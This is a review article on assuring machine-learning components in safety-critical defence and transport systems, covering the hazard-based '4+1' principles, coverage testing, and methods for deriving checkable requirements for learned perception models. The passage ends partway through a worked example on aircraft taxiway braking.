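# Assuring machine learning and other non-traditional software in defence: hazard-based principles and unsolved problems

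## How safety-critical software is assured, and why learned software is different

Safety-critical software is software whose failure could injure or kill people. Thomas (2017), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguishes it from safety-related software, where the risk is fairly small. The interlocking that keeps a railway's signals and points in agreement is safety-critical, while a domestic oven's temperature controller is only safety-related. Over the past four decades or so, engineers have developed standard methods for showing that safety-critical software is fit to use. These methods start from written requirements and end in source code that a person can read and check.

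Established assurance methods fit machine learning badly. A trained neural network gets its behaviour from examples, so a reader can learn very little about what it will do from its source code. Researchers in UK defence call software *non-traditional* when its behaviour does not come mainly from the structure of its source code. Whether the established methods can be extended to cover such software matters to anyone who wants to put a trained network into a vehicle, an aircraft or a weapon.

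When a driver brakes hard on a wet road, a wheel can lock (stop turning) and slide. In a car with anti-lock brakes, a computer measures the speed of each wheel, eases the brake pressure on a wheel that is about to lock, and restores it a fraction of a second later. A *hazard* is a condition of the whole system that can lead to an accident. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly) gives unintended release of braking as an example. Software does no harm on its own, but it can contribute to a hazard through what it controls or monitors. Engineers look for these contributions using techniques such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a hazard to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For each contribution, they write a *software safety requirement*, which states what the software must or must not do to avoid contributing to the hazard.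 For anti-lock brakes, one requirement might be that the software never releases the pressure on a wheel unless that wheel is about to lock.

*Assurance* is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property such as safety. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a short 2021 guide from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), notes that assurance is not a guarantee. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes a *safety case* as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A safety case for a family car's brakes on public roads would therefore not carry over to an armoured vehicle on ice. Dstl also wants the case to include evidence from people who tried to make the system misbehave, and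 suspects that a team with no such evidence has not looked hard enough.

Some industries rely more on standards than on safety cases. The leading example is aircraft software, whose main standard, DO-178, lists objectives that developers must meet. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, argues that the two approaches are similar in substance, because the committee behind a standard has in effect worked out a general safety argument for a whole class of systems, even though most of it is not written down. This matters for machine learning because an unwritten argument can have premises that nobody notices until a new kind of software violates them.

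### From a requirement to tested code

Aircraft engineers analyse a design for safety through its systems and subsystems, down to a certain level. Below that level, they set requirements for a component and check only whether it meets them. According to Rushby, software falls below that level, so most of the work on software is about correctness.

The brake shows how the work goes, with figures invented for the purpose. The system requirement is that the car keeps its braking while the driver presses the pedal. From it engineers derive a high-level requirement on the software: release the pressure on a wheel only when that wheel is about to lock. A low-level requirement then adds enough detail for a programmer to write code. It might define the slip of a wheel as

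s = (v − u) / v

where v is the speed of the car and u the speed of the wheel's rim, so that a freely rolling wheel has a slip of 0 and a locked wheel a slip of 1. The software must open the release valve if s is above 0.2 and v is above 5 km/h, and must otherwise keep it closed. The source code for this is one "if" statement with two conditions. Under the aviation standard, as Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains, developers must be able to trace every high-level requirement down to code and every piece of code back up to a requirement.

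Ashmore and Sharp (2022), in *Generic Assurance Topics for Any Type of Programmable Content*, list three ways that turning requirements into a program can fail: the developer misunderstands the requirements, expected behaviour is missing, or unexpected behaviour is present. Clear, complete and consistent requirements protect against misunderstanding. So does deriving the tests and the program separately from the same requirements. If a phrase such as "about to lock" can mean two things, the tester and the programmer may well read it differently, and a test will fail.

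Tests derived from requirements also protect against missing behaviour. A tester sets the slip to 0.19 and then 0.21, sets the speed on either side of 5 km/h, and checks the valve each time. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) points out that testing against requirements is feasible because the list of them is finite, whereas trying every possible input is infeasible.

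Such tests can still miss behaviour that no requirement mentions. Suppose the programmer has left in a routine that opens all the release valves, so that a mechanic can bleed air from the brake lines. No requirement describes the routine, so no tester writes a test for it, but it could cause the very hazard that the process began with. *Structural coverage* is largely meant to catch such code. Engineers run the requirements-based tests while recording which parts of the program execute. The bleeding routine shows up as code that never ran, and somebody then has to remove it, justify it or write the missing requirement. The tester could not have guessed from the requirements that it was there. Hayhurst and colleagues note that different programmers will implement even a trivial requirement, such as setting x to twice y, in different ways, such as 2 × y, y + y or y / 0.5.

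The weakest measure of test coverage, statement coverage, requires only that every statement run at least once. A single test with high slip and high speed achieves this for the brake's "if" statement, and it would pass even if the programmer had typed "or" instead of the required "and". A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. One of these tests must combine high slip with very low speed, where the valve should stay closed. The mistaken "or" would open it, so the test would fail. Aviation standards require this stricter measure only for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

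A coverage figure means little unless the tests check behaviour against requirements. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski rejects a sales pitch that has developers switch on coverage measurement during start-up and "cover" perhaps half the code at once. Rushby identifies further purposes of the coverage objective that the standard does not state explicitly. Tests written from the requirements can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are nearly as detailed as the code. A team that replaced coverage with another form of thorough testing could unknowingly lose this incentive to write detailed requirements.

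The evidence that these practices work is encouraging, but their effect is hard to separate from that of other factors. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error. He partly credited factors outside the standard, including experienced companies, slow change and the careful investigation of every accident. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft have since crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor reading.

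### Two assumptions that a neural network breaks

*Progress Towards the Assurance of Non-Traditional Software* (Lennon and Ashmore, 2017) identifies two assumptions behind the traditional path: that the system's requirements link directly to the implementation, and that the structure of the source code governs what the program does when it runs. Both hold for the brake, where an engineer can point to the line of code that implements the requirement and would have to change that line to change the behaviour. Coverage depends heavily on the second assumption, because if data rather than code determined the program's behaviour, running all of the code would prove very little.

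In a neural network data does decide. The network consists of many small units. Each one multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds up the products and a further constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A single unit with two inputs is enough to show the difficulty. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, set both weights to 1, and let the unit output 1 if

x₁ + x₂ + b > 0

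and 0 otherwise. With b = −1.5 the unit outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is a logical "and". With b = −0.5 it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, which is a logical "or". The code is identical in the two cases. It contains one decision with one condition, and two tests are enough to produce both outcomes: both inputs at 1, then both at 0. Those tests satisfy the strictest coverage measure that the aviation standard asks for, and they give the same results whether the unit computes "and" or "or". The mistake that coverage would have exposed in the brake's code now sits in the value of a constant, where the measure does not reach.

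The same is true of practical networks, which have millions of weights or more. Lennon and Ashmore observe that developers could train the same generic network software to perform two very different functions. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson conclude in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) that high branch coverage of the code for a network's units reveals little, if anything, about how the trained network behaves.

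Learned software is also harder to trace to its requirements. Nobody can point to the weights that implement "recognise a stop sign", because the task depends on a great many weights that also help to recognise other signs. When a test fails, a programmer who finds the fault in the brake's code can correct a line and say what else the correction affects, but according to Dstl's guide, it can be hard to know what to change in a trained network.

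Conventional and learned software differ in degree. A network's structure, such as its number of layers, affects what it can do, and conventional software also depends on data, for which aviation has a separate standard. The brake's threshold of 0.2 might well be stored in a table of settings outside the code. But an engineer can say what that threshold does and which requirement it serves, which nobody can do for one weight among millions. Lennon and Ashmore asked how to enhance the existing approach, starting from the "four plus one" principles of software safety that Hawkins and colleagues had drawn from existing standards.

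Ashmore worked at Dstl, and defence has reasons to run into this problem early. Armed forces want machines that can go into dangerous places and cope with events nobody planned for. According to Dstl's guide, this ability to respond to the unexpected makes autonomous systems both valuable and hard to assure. Armed forces also face opponents who will study a system to defeat it, for instance by tampering with a small part of its training data. Military programmes increasingly deliver software in increments, so testers may be accepting one version while developers are changing the next. Makers of self-driving cars share several of these difficulties, but they don't usually face a determined opponent.

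### How developers make a learned component

When developers give up written low-level requirements, it is usually because nobody can write them. For example, no specification describes what a pedestrian looks like in terms of the brightness of individual pixels. Ashmore and Sharp note that developers typically turn to machine learning for problems without a complete and verifiable set of requirements, and that conventional code may be the better choice where such a set exists.

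Ashmore and colleagues divide the work into four stages. One of their examples is a component that classifies British road signs for a self-driving car. In the first stage, *data management*, developers collect pictures of signs, label each with the correct answer, and add artificial examples where real ones would be too expensive or dangerous to obtain. This stage produces separate data sets for training and verification. Dstl compares using one set for both to giving a student the exam paper together with the answers.

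*Model learning* comes next. Developers choose a type of network and a *loss function*, which measures how wrong an output is. *Training* is then a search for the weights w that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

Here f(xᵢ; w) is the network's output for picture xᵢ, yᵢ is the correct label, and ℓ is the loss for that one picture. The training algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce L. The network with its final weights is the *model*. Choosing ℓ already involves a judgement about safety, because mistaking a stop sign for a 50 mph limit is much worse than some other errors, and a loss function that counts all errors equally does not reflect that.

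A low loss shows only that the model does well on the pictures it was trained with. The car needs *generalisation*, which is good performance on inputs that were not in the training data. Developers look for evidence of this during *model verification*, when they run the model on the verification set and measure its error. They may also try to prove mathematically that the model has certain properties. If the results are poor, they return to an earlier stage to get more data or train again. The word "validation" causes confusion between the two professions, because machine-learning developers use it for the frequent checks they make during training, while software engineers use it for an independent check that the system meets its users' needs.

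In the *deployment* stage, engineers connect the model to the rest of the system, monitor it in use and update it. A *learned component* is the trained model together with the processing directly around it, such as the code that crops and scales each picture. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *2.3 Implementing requirements using ML*, mention applications that are updated weekly or even nightly. Each update can change the component's behaviour without changing its source code.

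### Repeatable, yet hard to predict

Once training has stopped, a network applies a fixed series of multiplications and additions to its input, so the same picture produces the same output. Engineers call such a program *deterministic*. Determinism lets them reproduce a failure and study it.

A trained model does not always give the same output for the same input. Some models keep learning in service, so their weights change. Others, including most chatbots, deliberately use random numbers when they produce an output. Hardware can also affect the result. Developers often train a model on large machines and then run it on smaller ones that store numbers less precisely, and the difference in rounding can change the output in a borderline case. Ashmore and Sharp warn that on a chip with several kinds of processor, the program may even run on one that the developer did not expect. They suggest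 doing all post-training evaluation on the hardware that the system will use.

But even perfect repeatability only lets engineers predict what the software will do with inputs they have already tested, and most inputs in service will be new. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take 256 to the power of 150,528 different values, a number with more than 360,000 digits, so any test programme can cover only a negligible fraction of them.

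The brake also has far more possible inputs than anyone could test, but this hardly matters because at normal speeds every slip above 0.2 takes the same path through the code. Anyone can see this from the "if" statement, so a test at 0.21 can stand for all the others. Engineers cannot easily tell which pictures a trained network will treat alike. How similar two pictures look is a poor guide, because changes too small for a person to see can produce a wrong output. A model can also *overfit*, which means it matches particular examples so closely that it does worse on everything else. For these reasons, Dstl's guide treats the number of correct answers on a test set as grounds for confidence about that data only. A road-sign model that gets 99 per cent of its verification pictures right may still fail on a sign half covered with snow.

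## The hazard-based principles and the defence proposal to extend them

Engineers following the "four plus one" principles determine how a system's errors could cause harm before they consider its code. A model that misreads one road sign in a hundred may do no harm or may kill someone, depending on which signs it misreads and what the car does next. Hawkins and colleagues, at the University of York, drew the principles from the main software standards for aircraft, cars and industrial equipment. They think these standards share a small core, despite differences in terminology and recommended methods. They feared that engineers who treat a standard as a checklist lose sight of what its requirements are for.

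### What the five principles require

Principle 1 reads: "Software safety requirements shall be defined to address the software contribution to system hazards." Engineers apply it before anyone designs the software's internals. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the principle with infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient at a set rate. In some pumps the software read a single key press as several, so a nurse who entered 10 mL an hour could set the rate to 100. A requirement should describe such a failure specifically enough to test for it, because a general requirement that the software be correct would not have led anyone to check the keypad.

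Principle 2 concerns *decomposition*, the stepwise breakdown of a requirement into more detailed ones: "The intent of the software safety requirements shall be maintained throughout requirements decomposition." In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus landing at Warsaw in heavy rain could not slow down in time and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died. The designers had started from a sound requirement that the spoilers (wing panels that help slow the aircraft) and the thrust reversers must not deploy until the aircraft is on the ground, because deploying them in the air could be catastrophic. The detailed requirements defined "on the ground" as enough weight on both main landing-gear legs or, for the spoilers only, wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The pilot had banked the aircraft against an expected crosswind, so it touched down on one leg, and the wheel on that leg slid over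 the water without spinning up. The software therefore classified the aircraft as still flying, and the pilot could not override the software.

Principle 3 is that "software safety requirements shall be satisfied." Developers have to show this with evidence, and testing is the most familiar kind. When NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, the software had probably shut down the descent engines too early in response to a brief false signal from the touchdown sensors. NASA's engineers had not tested thoroughly enough how the software would respond to such signals. Hawkins and colleagues do not prescribe particular verification methods, partly because the right ones depend on the technology used to build the software, so the principle can also apply to technologies that have no readable code.

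Software can meet valid requirements and still be dangerous if those requirements miss a hazard. Principle 4 therefore adds: "Hazardous behaviour of the software shall be identified and mitigated." Such behaviour can be a side effect of a design decision. In 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur gave its crew false warnings, and its autopilot began to behave dangerously. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had rightly ignored it and used a backup. But after a restart, the software no longer treated that accelerometer as faulty, so when the backup also failed, the software went back to using the broken one. Hazardous behaviour can also come from a mistake. During the first Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. One cause was an imprecise conversion between two number formats,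 which produced an error that grew the longer the system ran.

The last principle is numbered 4+1 because it applies to each of the other four. It requires that the "confidence established in addressing the software safety principles" be "commensurate to the contribution of the software to system risk". If the primary flight computer of a Boeing 777 fails, the crew could lose control of the aircraft, so its developers produced extensive evidence, including mathematical proofs. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one. Engineers judged that the two were unlikely to fail in the same way, so they accepted less evidence for the software than they would have needed without the backup.

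### Why the principles start from hazards

The software at Warsaw met its detailed requirements, so checking the code against them would have found nothing wrong. The mistake was in translating a sound intention into two measurable conditions, and finding it required thinking about wet runways and crosswinds. This is the strongest reason for putting hazards before correctness.

Starting from hazards also directs effort towards the errors that affect safety. Hawkins and colleagues stress that principle 4 covers only errors that could lead to hazardous behaviour, not software quality in general. They concede that nobody can realistically trace every error to a hazard. For now, they accept general good practice if experience links the kind of error it prevents to past incidents.

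A further advantage for learned components is that engineers can say which mistakes would be dangerous without fully specifying what a stop sign looks like. For example, they can require that the car must not drive past a stop sign because the model classified it as a speed limit sign. They can write this requirement without knowing whether a neural network or a hand-written program will recognise the signs.

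The advantage is smaller where nearly every mistake does harm. In *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety*, Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2018) discuss a fictitious medical system that looks at a scan and then starts treatment, gives the all-clear or asks for another image. None of these is always safe. The treatment has unpleasant side effects, and a false all-clear leaves a sick patient untreated. Even a needless second scan causes worry, and it delays treatment for a patient who needs it. Hazard analysis can still rank these errors by severity, but it can't dismiss many of them as harmless.

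Existing standards cover the principles unevenly. Hawkins and colleagues found plenty of guidance on satisfying requirements, but weaker guidance on recording why a detailed requirement preserves the intent of the one above it (principle 2). The standards are weakest on looking for new hazards while the software is being built (principle 4), because they treat safety analysis as a system-level activity. The aircraft standard DO-178C, for example, allows developers to report a safety issue upwards but does not explicitly require them to look for issues that emerge during development. Existing practice therefore offers the least help with principles 2 and 4 to anyone extending the principles to machine learning.

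### The proposal of 2017 and the project that followed

Lennon and Ashmore presented their paper at the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium in Bristol in February 2017. Dick Selwood, a freelance writer, reported on the event in *Safety Systems* (2017), the newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, which runs the symposium. According to Selwood, the two saw promise in the existing principles, analysed how to apply them to machine learning, and added another, proposing the result as "Four Plus Two". Selwood does not say what the new principle was, and his account is imprecise on at least one technical point. He describes neural networks as changing code, but training changes their weights.

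The new name does not seem to have caught on. Ashmore's later papers, with Alec Banks in 2019 and James Sharp in 2022, refer to the "4+1" principles. The clearest successor to the 2017 paper, a project funded by Dstl and led by the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash, does too. *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning* (McCloskey, Allsopp and Carter, 2019), a short paper for the undersea defence technology conference UDT, describes the project. It cites Lennon and Ashmore in support of a hazard-centric approach but lists five principles, not six.

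The project aimed to produce a generic structure for the safety argument of any autonomous system that uses machine learning. Its scope matched that of an ordinary safety case for a product's design. The partners included the universities of York and Bristol, the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and SeeByte, a company with experience of putting autonomy on maritime platforms. The structure had to work for several kinds of learning, including supervised learning, where developers supply the correct answers, and reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. McCloskey and colleagues start from hazards because this makes the argument more direct, and so simpler, and because the argument then does not depend on whether the system works at sea, in the air or on a road.

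Four of the defence proposal's principles repeat the 2013 wording, but the second now reads "Software detailed design shall embody the intent of the software safety requirements." The original wording depends on a chain of increasingly detailed requirements, which a learned component does not have. The new wording requires only a design. Developers design a learned component by choosing the training data, the type of network and the loss function, and they can ask whether each choice serves the safety requirement. For example, a loss function that weights each error by how dangerous it is would carry some of the intent into the model, even without a written low-level requirement.

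McCloskey and colleagues make little use of this opening. When they explain why principle 2 is difficult, they still write about the "hierarchical decomposition" of requirements, as if the wording had not changed. The table lists the difficulty they find with each principle and what they suggest doing about it.

| Principle | Difficulty for machine learning | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| 1: requirements address the hazards | Developers may be unable to list every situation that the system will meet, so they cannot list every failure. Requirements that are safe one at a time may interact unsafely. | Work from partial specifications |
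| 2: the design embodies the intent of the requirements | Developers proceed by trial and error, and the parts of the software depend heavily on one another. Requirements and design decisions form a network, not a hierarchy. | Justify every design step, allowing for its dependencies |
| 3: the software satisfies the requirements | Learned software can be hard to interpret and may not be fully deterministic, which limits analysis. Even a vast number of tests cannot prove that a requirement holds for every input. | None given |
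| 4: developers find and mitigate hazardous behaviour | A design decision can have unexpected effects through its links with earlier decisions. | Track the dependencies, and look for weaknesses in the data, learning algorithm, model and evaluation criteria |
| 4+1: confidence matches the risk | Learned software has no assurance levels of its own to set how rigorous its development must be. | Argue for confidence case by case until practitioners agree on good practice |

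McCloskey and colleagues only outline these suggestions and do not try them on a real system. Some look demanding, since developers who retrain a model many times, changing the data on one run and the network on the next, would have to justify a great many steps. A partial specification lets work begin, but it does not cover the situations that nobody thought of, and those caused the difficulty. The blank beside principle 3 is the most serious gap, because without evidence that the software meets its requirements, the rest of the argument has little to support.

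### Which principles machine learning could meet in 2019

In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, Banks and Ashmore (2019), both then at Dstl, judged that the practices of the time could arguably meet only two of the principles well enough for machine learning: principle 1, on deriving requirements from hazards, and principle 4+1, on matching confidence to risk. Their judgement concerns the behaviour of the trained model. The learning algorithm is ordinary software, and developers can specify it, break down its requirements and test it in the usual way.

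The road-sign component shows what they mean. Engineers can satisfy principle 1 by analysing the car as a whole and deriving the requirement that the software never report a speed limit where there is a stop sign. Principle 2 fails because nobody can specify the model's exact behaviour in low-level requirements. Principle 3 is undermined because verification cannot assure that behaviour across all the pictures the car's camera might take, and principle 4 because engineers cannot predict the behaviour well enough to find the hazards in it. Alexander and colleagues had already pointed to reports that small paper stickers on road signs could trick a car's vision system, a failure that engineers would be unlikely to foresee from the requirements. They listed such "unknown unknowns" among the problems that might have no solution.

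Banks and Ashmore give no separate argument for their optimism about principles 1 and 4+1, and the Frazer-Nash project found difficulties under both. On principle 1, the two papers seem to address different problems. McCloskey and colleagues worry about systems that work in an open environment, where nobody can list every situation in advance. Hand-written software would have the same problem, so it is not specific to machine learning, but it still matters in practice because developers tend to choose machine learning for these environments.

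The optimism about principle 4+1 fits only one of its two parts. Engineers can decide how much confidence a learned component needs as they would for any other component, by working out what would happen if it failed. Obtaining that confidence is harder, because a team that cannot show that principles 2, 3 and 4 hold has little ground for confidence in them. Modest evidence may be enough if the component contributes little to the risk, but if lives depend on it directly, the team will be unable to reach the confidence it needs.

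Banks and Ashmore accept that engineers might work around some of these problems by containing the component's behaviour, for instance with a monitor, but warn that this could cancel the benefits of using machine learning. Alexander and colleagues raised the same concern a year earlier, that a monitor that gives strong guarantees about the whole system may leave the autonomous part too little freedom to be useful.

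Because the principles are so hard to meet one at a time, Banks and Ashmore suggest that considering them together may be more productive. They then concentrate on principle 2, treating the training data as an abstract form of the missing low-level requirements and listing nine areas in which developers need confidence in it. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, also finds in a notice on AI that the significant differences from traditional software lie especially in low-level requirements and their verification. It says it cannot yet prescribe a way to resolve these differences without *architectural mitigation*, which means protection built into the rest of the system.

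### Three questions as an alternative

By 2022 Ashmore had doubts about the principles themselves. Ashmore and Sharp argue that the principles summarise current practice so well that, in many people's minds, they are "wedded tightly" to traditional software and to the stepwise decomposition of requirements. Ashmore and Sharp therefore think the principles are poorly suited to new kinds of program, and cite the 2017 paper in support.

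Ashmore and Sharp replace the principles with three questions, one for each way a program can fail its requirements: Have its developers misunderstood the requirements? Is some expected behaviour missing? Is some unexpected behaviour present? The questions do not mention requirements-based tests or structural coverage, so developers can answer them in other ways. Ashmore and Sharp try the questions on a neural network that recognises objects in an autonomous vehicle's camera images, and they treat the hardware under separate headings.

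Training data can introduce a misunderstanding, for example if a car meant for British roads is trained on German road signs. Ashmore and Sharp also want people to be able to interpret the model's behaviour, on single pictures and on whole classes of picture, and they want independent checks on the kinds of input the vehicle is likely to meet.

A model can have good overall accuracy and still not behave as its users expect. Mistaking a pedestrian for a road marking is likely to be worse than mistaking a 50 mph sign for a 30 mph sign, so users would expect the model to make the first error less often. The performance measure has to reflect how serious each error is. The test environment also has to resemble the real world closely enough, but for an open-ended task it is hard to know which parts of the world to include.

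Ashmore and Sharp rely mainly on broad data to guard against unexpected behaviour. The training set should cover enough types of object in enough kinds of weather and light, and the tests should include the inputs the model would receive if another part of the vehicle, such as a camera, failed. This protects less well than structural coverage does for ordinary code, because even a broad data set contains only the conditions that somebody thought to include or happened to record.

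The three questions also cover less than the principles. Ashmore and Sharp use them to ask whether a program meets its users' expectations, and leave it to a wider safety argument to show that meeting those expectations would make the system safe. Someone who asked only whether unexpected behaviour was present could not tell a harmless oddity from a lethal one. Ashmore and Sharp's pedestrian example depends on somebody having already decided which error is worse. Principle 1 covers that decision, so the questions can at best replace the later principles.

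The complaint about decomposition is really about habit, because only principle 2 mentions decomposition. Ashmore had already separated intent from decomposition in a University of York blog post, *The importance of intent* (2019). The post considers how software can tell that an aircraft is on the ground, the problem that designers had failed to solve in the Warsaw accident. A designer might fit each main leg with a switch that detects weight, then add a condition on wheel speed in case a switch breaks. But a crosswind might put the aircraft down on one leg, or a wheel might slide on a wet runway. Thinking about what the requirement is for produces a list of important cases, which Ashmore points out is useful even without formal decomposition. Developers of a learned component can ask how their training data represents each case and how their verification deals with it. They may not like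 the answers, since data on some failures is difficult or even unethical to collect.

Read this way, principle 2 still applies to machine learning, and the Frazer-Nash wording expresses it better than the original. But McCloskey and colleagues slipped back into the language of decomposition, which suggests that Ashmore and Sharp are right about the habit. The two approaches can also be combined. Ashmore and Sharp allow that the principles could still serve for a largely traditional program running on new hardware, but this does not help with a trained network.

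Other researchers continue to build on established safety practice instead of replacing it. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, analyse what makes safety arguments for AI-based systems uncertain and propose extensions to conventional assurance that, in combination, may partly close the gaps. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) traces safety principles from human organisations through software to AI and arrives at 20 precepts. It finds that some principles for human organisations apply to AI more directly than they do by way of software assurance. The evidence for this mapping is thin so far, since it comes from a workshop in which experienced practitioners judged whether the mapping looked right.

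The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA are exploring another route, a set of "overarching properties" that apply to a whole aircraft or system and not just to its software. In July 2026 the FAA published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, which uses these properties on a learned system at level A, the most demanding assurance level in civil aviation.

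## Turning system hazards into requirements on a learned component

Banks and Ashmore judged in 2019 that developers could arguably meet principle 1 for machine learning. To meet it, engineers must identify the hazards of the whole system, work out how the learned component could contribute to each, and write checkable requirements. Researchers have since tried this in detail, mostly on cars and aircraft. The difficult step has been turning a hazard into a numerical requirement for the model.

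### From a hazard to a checkable requirement

The infusion pumps that could turn a rate of 10 into 100 illustrate the whole sequence for conventional software. The hazard is that the pump delivers a drug much faster than the nurse intended. The software contributes by accepting repeated signals from a single key press, known as "key bounce". A checkable requirement might be that the software ignores any repeat signal from a key within a twentieth of a second of the first (the figure is invented). A tester can then simulate a bouncing key and count the digits.

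The software would still meet a generic requirement to deliver the rate it receives, because the error happens earlier, at the keypad. Hawkins and colleagues cite 87 recalls of infusion pumps in the United States between 2005 and 2009 and more than 56,000 reports of problems, about a third of them involving serious injuries, though software caused only some of the failures.

The generic requirement for a learned component is usually an accuracy figure. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) take an example from an existing safety case template. It includes a claim that the vehicle will have at most 89 crashes per million miles, and a claim that an object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images that contain them. The template doesn't connect the detector's accuracy to the crash rate. Another team had derived a more specific requirement,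 that a detector locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, from the requirement that the car stop when somebody is crossing. But Salay and colleagues point out that the team had no general method for such derivations.

Their own method looks for the pattern of errors that would cause a crash in a particular situation. In their case study, a car with a top speed of 40 km/h approaches a stopped car, and a detector processes ten laser scans a second. A tracking program keeps track of the stopped car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Using physics and simulation, they found that in the worst case, if braking is then interrupted for 0.48 seconds, or about five scans, the cars collide. A crash therefore takes at least 14 misses, and the requirement limits how often that happens. A single miss is harmless, and in this situation so is missing a car in another lane any number of times.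 *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the case and likewise counts a missed car as hazardous only inside a defined region.

If somebody may attack a system, its developers need to analyse possible attacks as well as accidental failures. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) therefore combines the car industry's hazard analysis with its threat analysis, which looks for ways to attack the system, to produce safety and security goals together. The proposal is for self-driving cars, but military vehicles need both kinds of goal at least as much.

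### Open environments and tasks without a specification

A pump has a small keypad and a few modes, so engineers can hope to list the ways its software could do harm, but they can't do this for a vehicle that has to perceive an open environment. Salay and colleagues therefore reserve part of the permitted crash rate for unlisted cases. Their case study leaves the size of this part blank, but they suggest estimating it from a US catalogue of the situations that precede crashes, which covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes and so leaves 0.6 per cent. As they acknowledge, this assumes that machines crash in the same situations as people do. A machine might well crash because it mistook a picture of a cyclist on the back of a lorry for a real one, which no human driver would do.

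Even in a familiar situation, the task may have no complete specification. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that nobody can write down the full conditions for being a pedestrian. By their count, a missing specification rules out about half of the verification and testing methods that the main car safety standard recommends, even if people can read the implementation. They reject a training set as a substitute because it is a finite list of examples, while a specification covers every possible input. People also apply such concepts inconsistently. The survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and gave the same label only 81 per cent of the time on average.

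Developers can sometimes replace a requirement that is hard to specify with a stronger one that is easier to specify. For example, "detect all obstacles within 10 metres" is stronger than "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but conventional code with radar or laser sensors can meet it. Salay and Czarnecki want developers to look for such a requirement before they turn to machine learning. The obstacle requirement is sufficient if the car only has to avoid whatever is in front of it, but it doesn't help when a collision is unavoidable and the car has to know which obstacle is a person.

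Where machine learning is necessary, they propose a *partial specification*, a rule that every pair of input and output must obey but that does not determine the right output for every input. They give two such rules for pedestrians. Anything 8 feet tall or more is not a pedestrian, and a standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is one. They also use *invariants*, which are changes to the input that should not change the output. For example, shifting a picture of a pedestrian sideways or adding snow to it should not change how the model classifies the pedestrian. Developers can use these rules to generate training data, test the finished model and check its outputs in service.

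These two rules leave many cases undecided, including some that a detector may get wrong, such as a wheelchair user half hidden by a parked car. A shop-window mannequin satisfies the second rule, so that rule needs information about context. The rules also depend on words such as "leg" and "arm", which are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian" is. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem and suggest using jointed wire-frame figures, which a program can fit to an image. A detector can also satisfy an invariant and still be wrong, for example by missing the same pedestrian both with and without snow.

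A more recent approach limits the error instead of defining the object. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) does this with *perception contracts*. For each true state of the system, such as a car's real position in its lane, a contract gives a set of outputs that the learned component might produce. The set has to be wide enough to include the component's actual outputs, and narrow enough for engineers to prove that the system stays safe whichever output in the set occurs. For instance, if the estimated position is never more than 20 cm out, they might be able to prove that the car stays in its lane. The proof covers only a stated part of the environment, and someone still has to show that the component meets its contract there.

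Developers also make the task smaller by defining the *operating conditions*. In the stopped-car study these were daytime driving in clear summer weather in a small German city. Developers use the definition to decide which data to collect, and operators use it to decide when not to use the vehicle. According to Shahbeigi and Hawkins, it is still unclear how detailed the definition should be, and the vehicle needs a way to detect that it has left the conditions. Even the defined conditions include rare cases, such as low sun shining straight into the camera on a clear summer's day. When a car fails to brake for somebody in dark clothing, the detector may be at fault, or developers may have made a wrong assumption about the light. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) treats such failures as mismatches between what people require, what they assume about the world and what the system does. Armed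 forces have a further difficulty because they often cannot wait for better weather and an opponent may choose the conditions.

### A worked example: missed signs on the taxiway

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) starts from a hazard and derives a limit on a model's error rate. The example is an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground, adapted from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). A forward-facing camera takes images while the aircraft taxis, and a neural network searches each image for a "no entry" sign. Ordinary code counts the detections in a fixed number of successive images and triggers a warning to the crew if there are enough.

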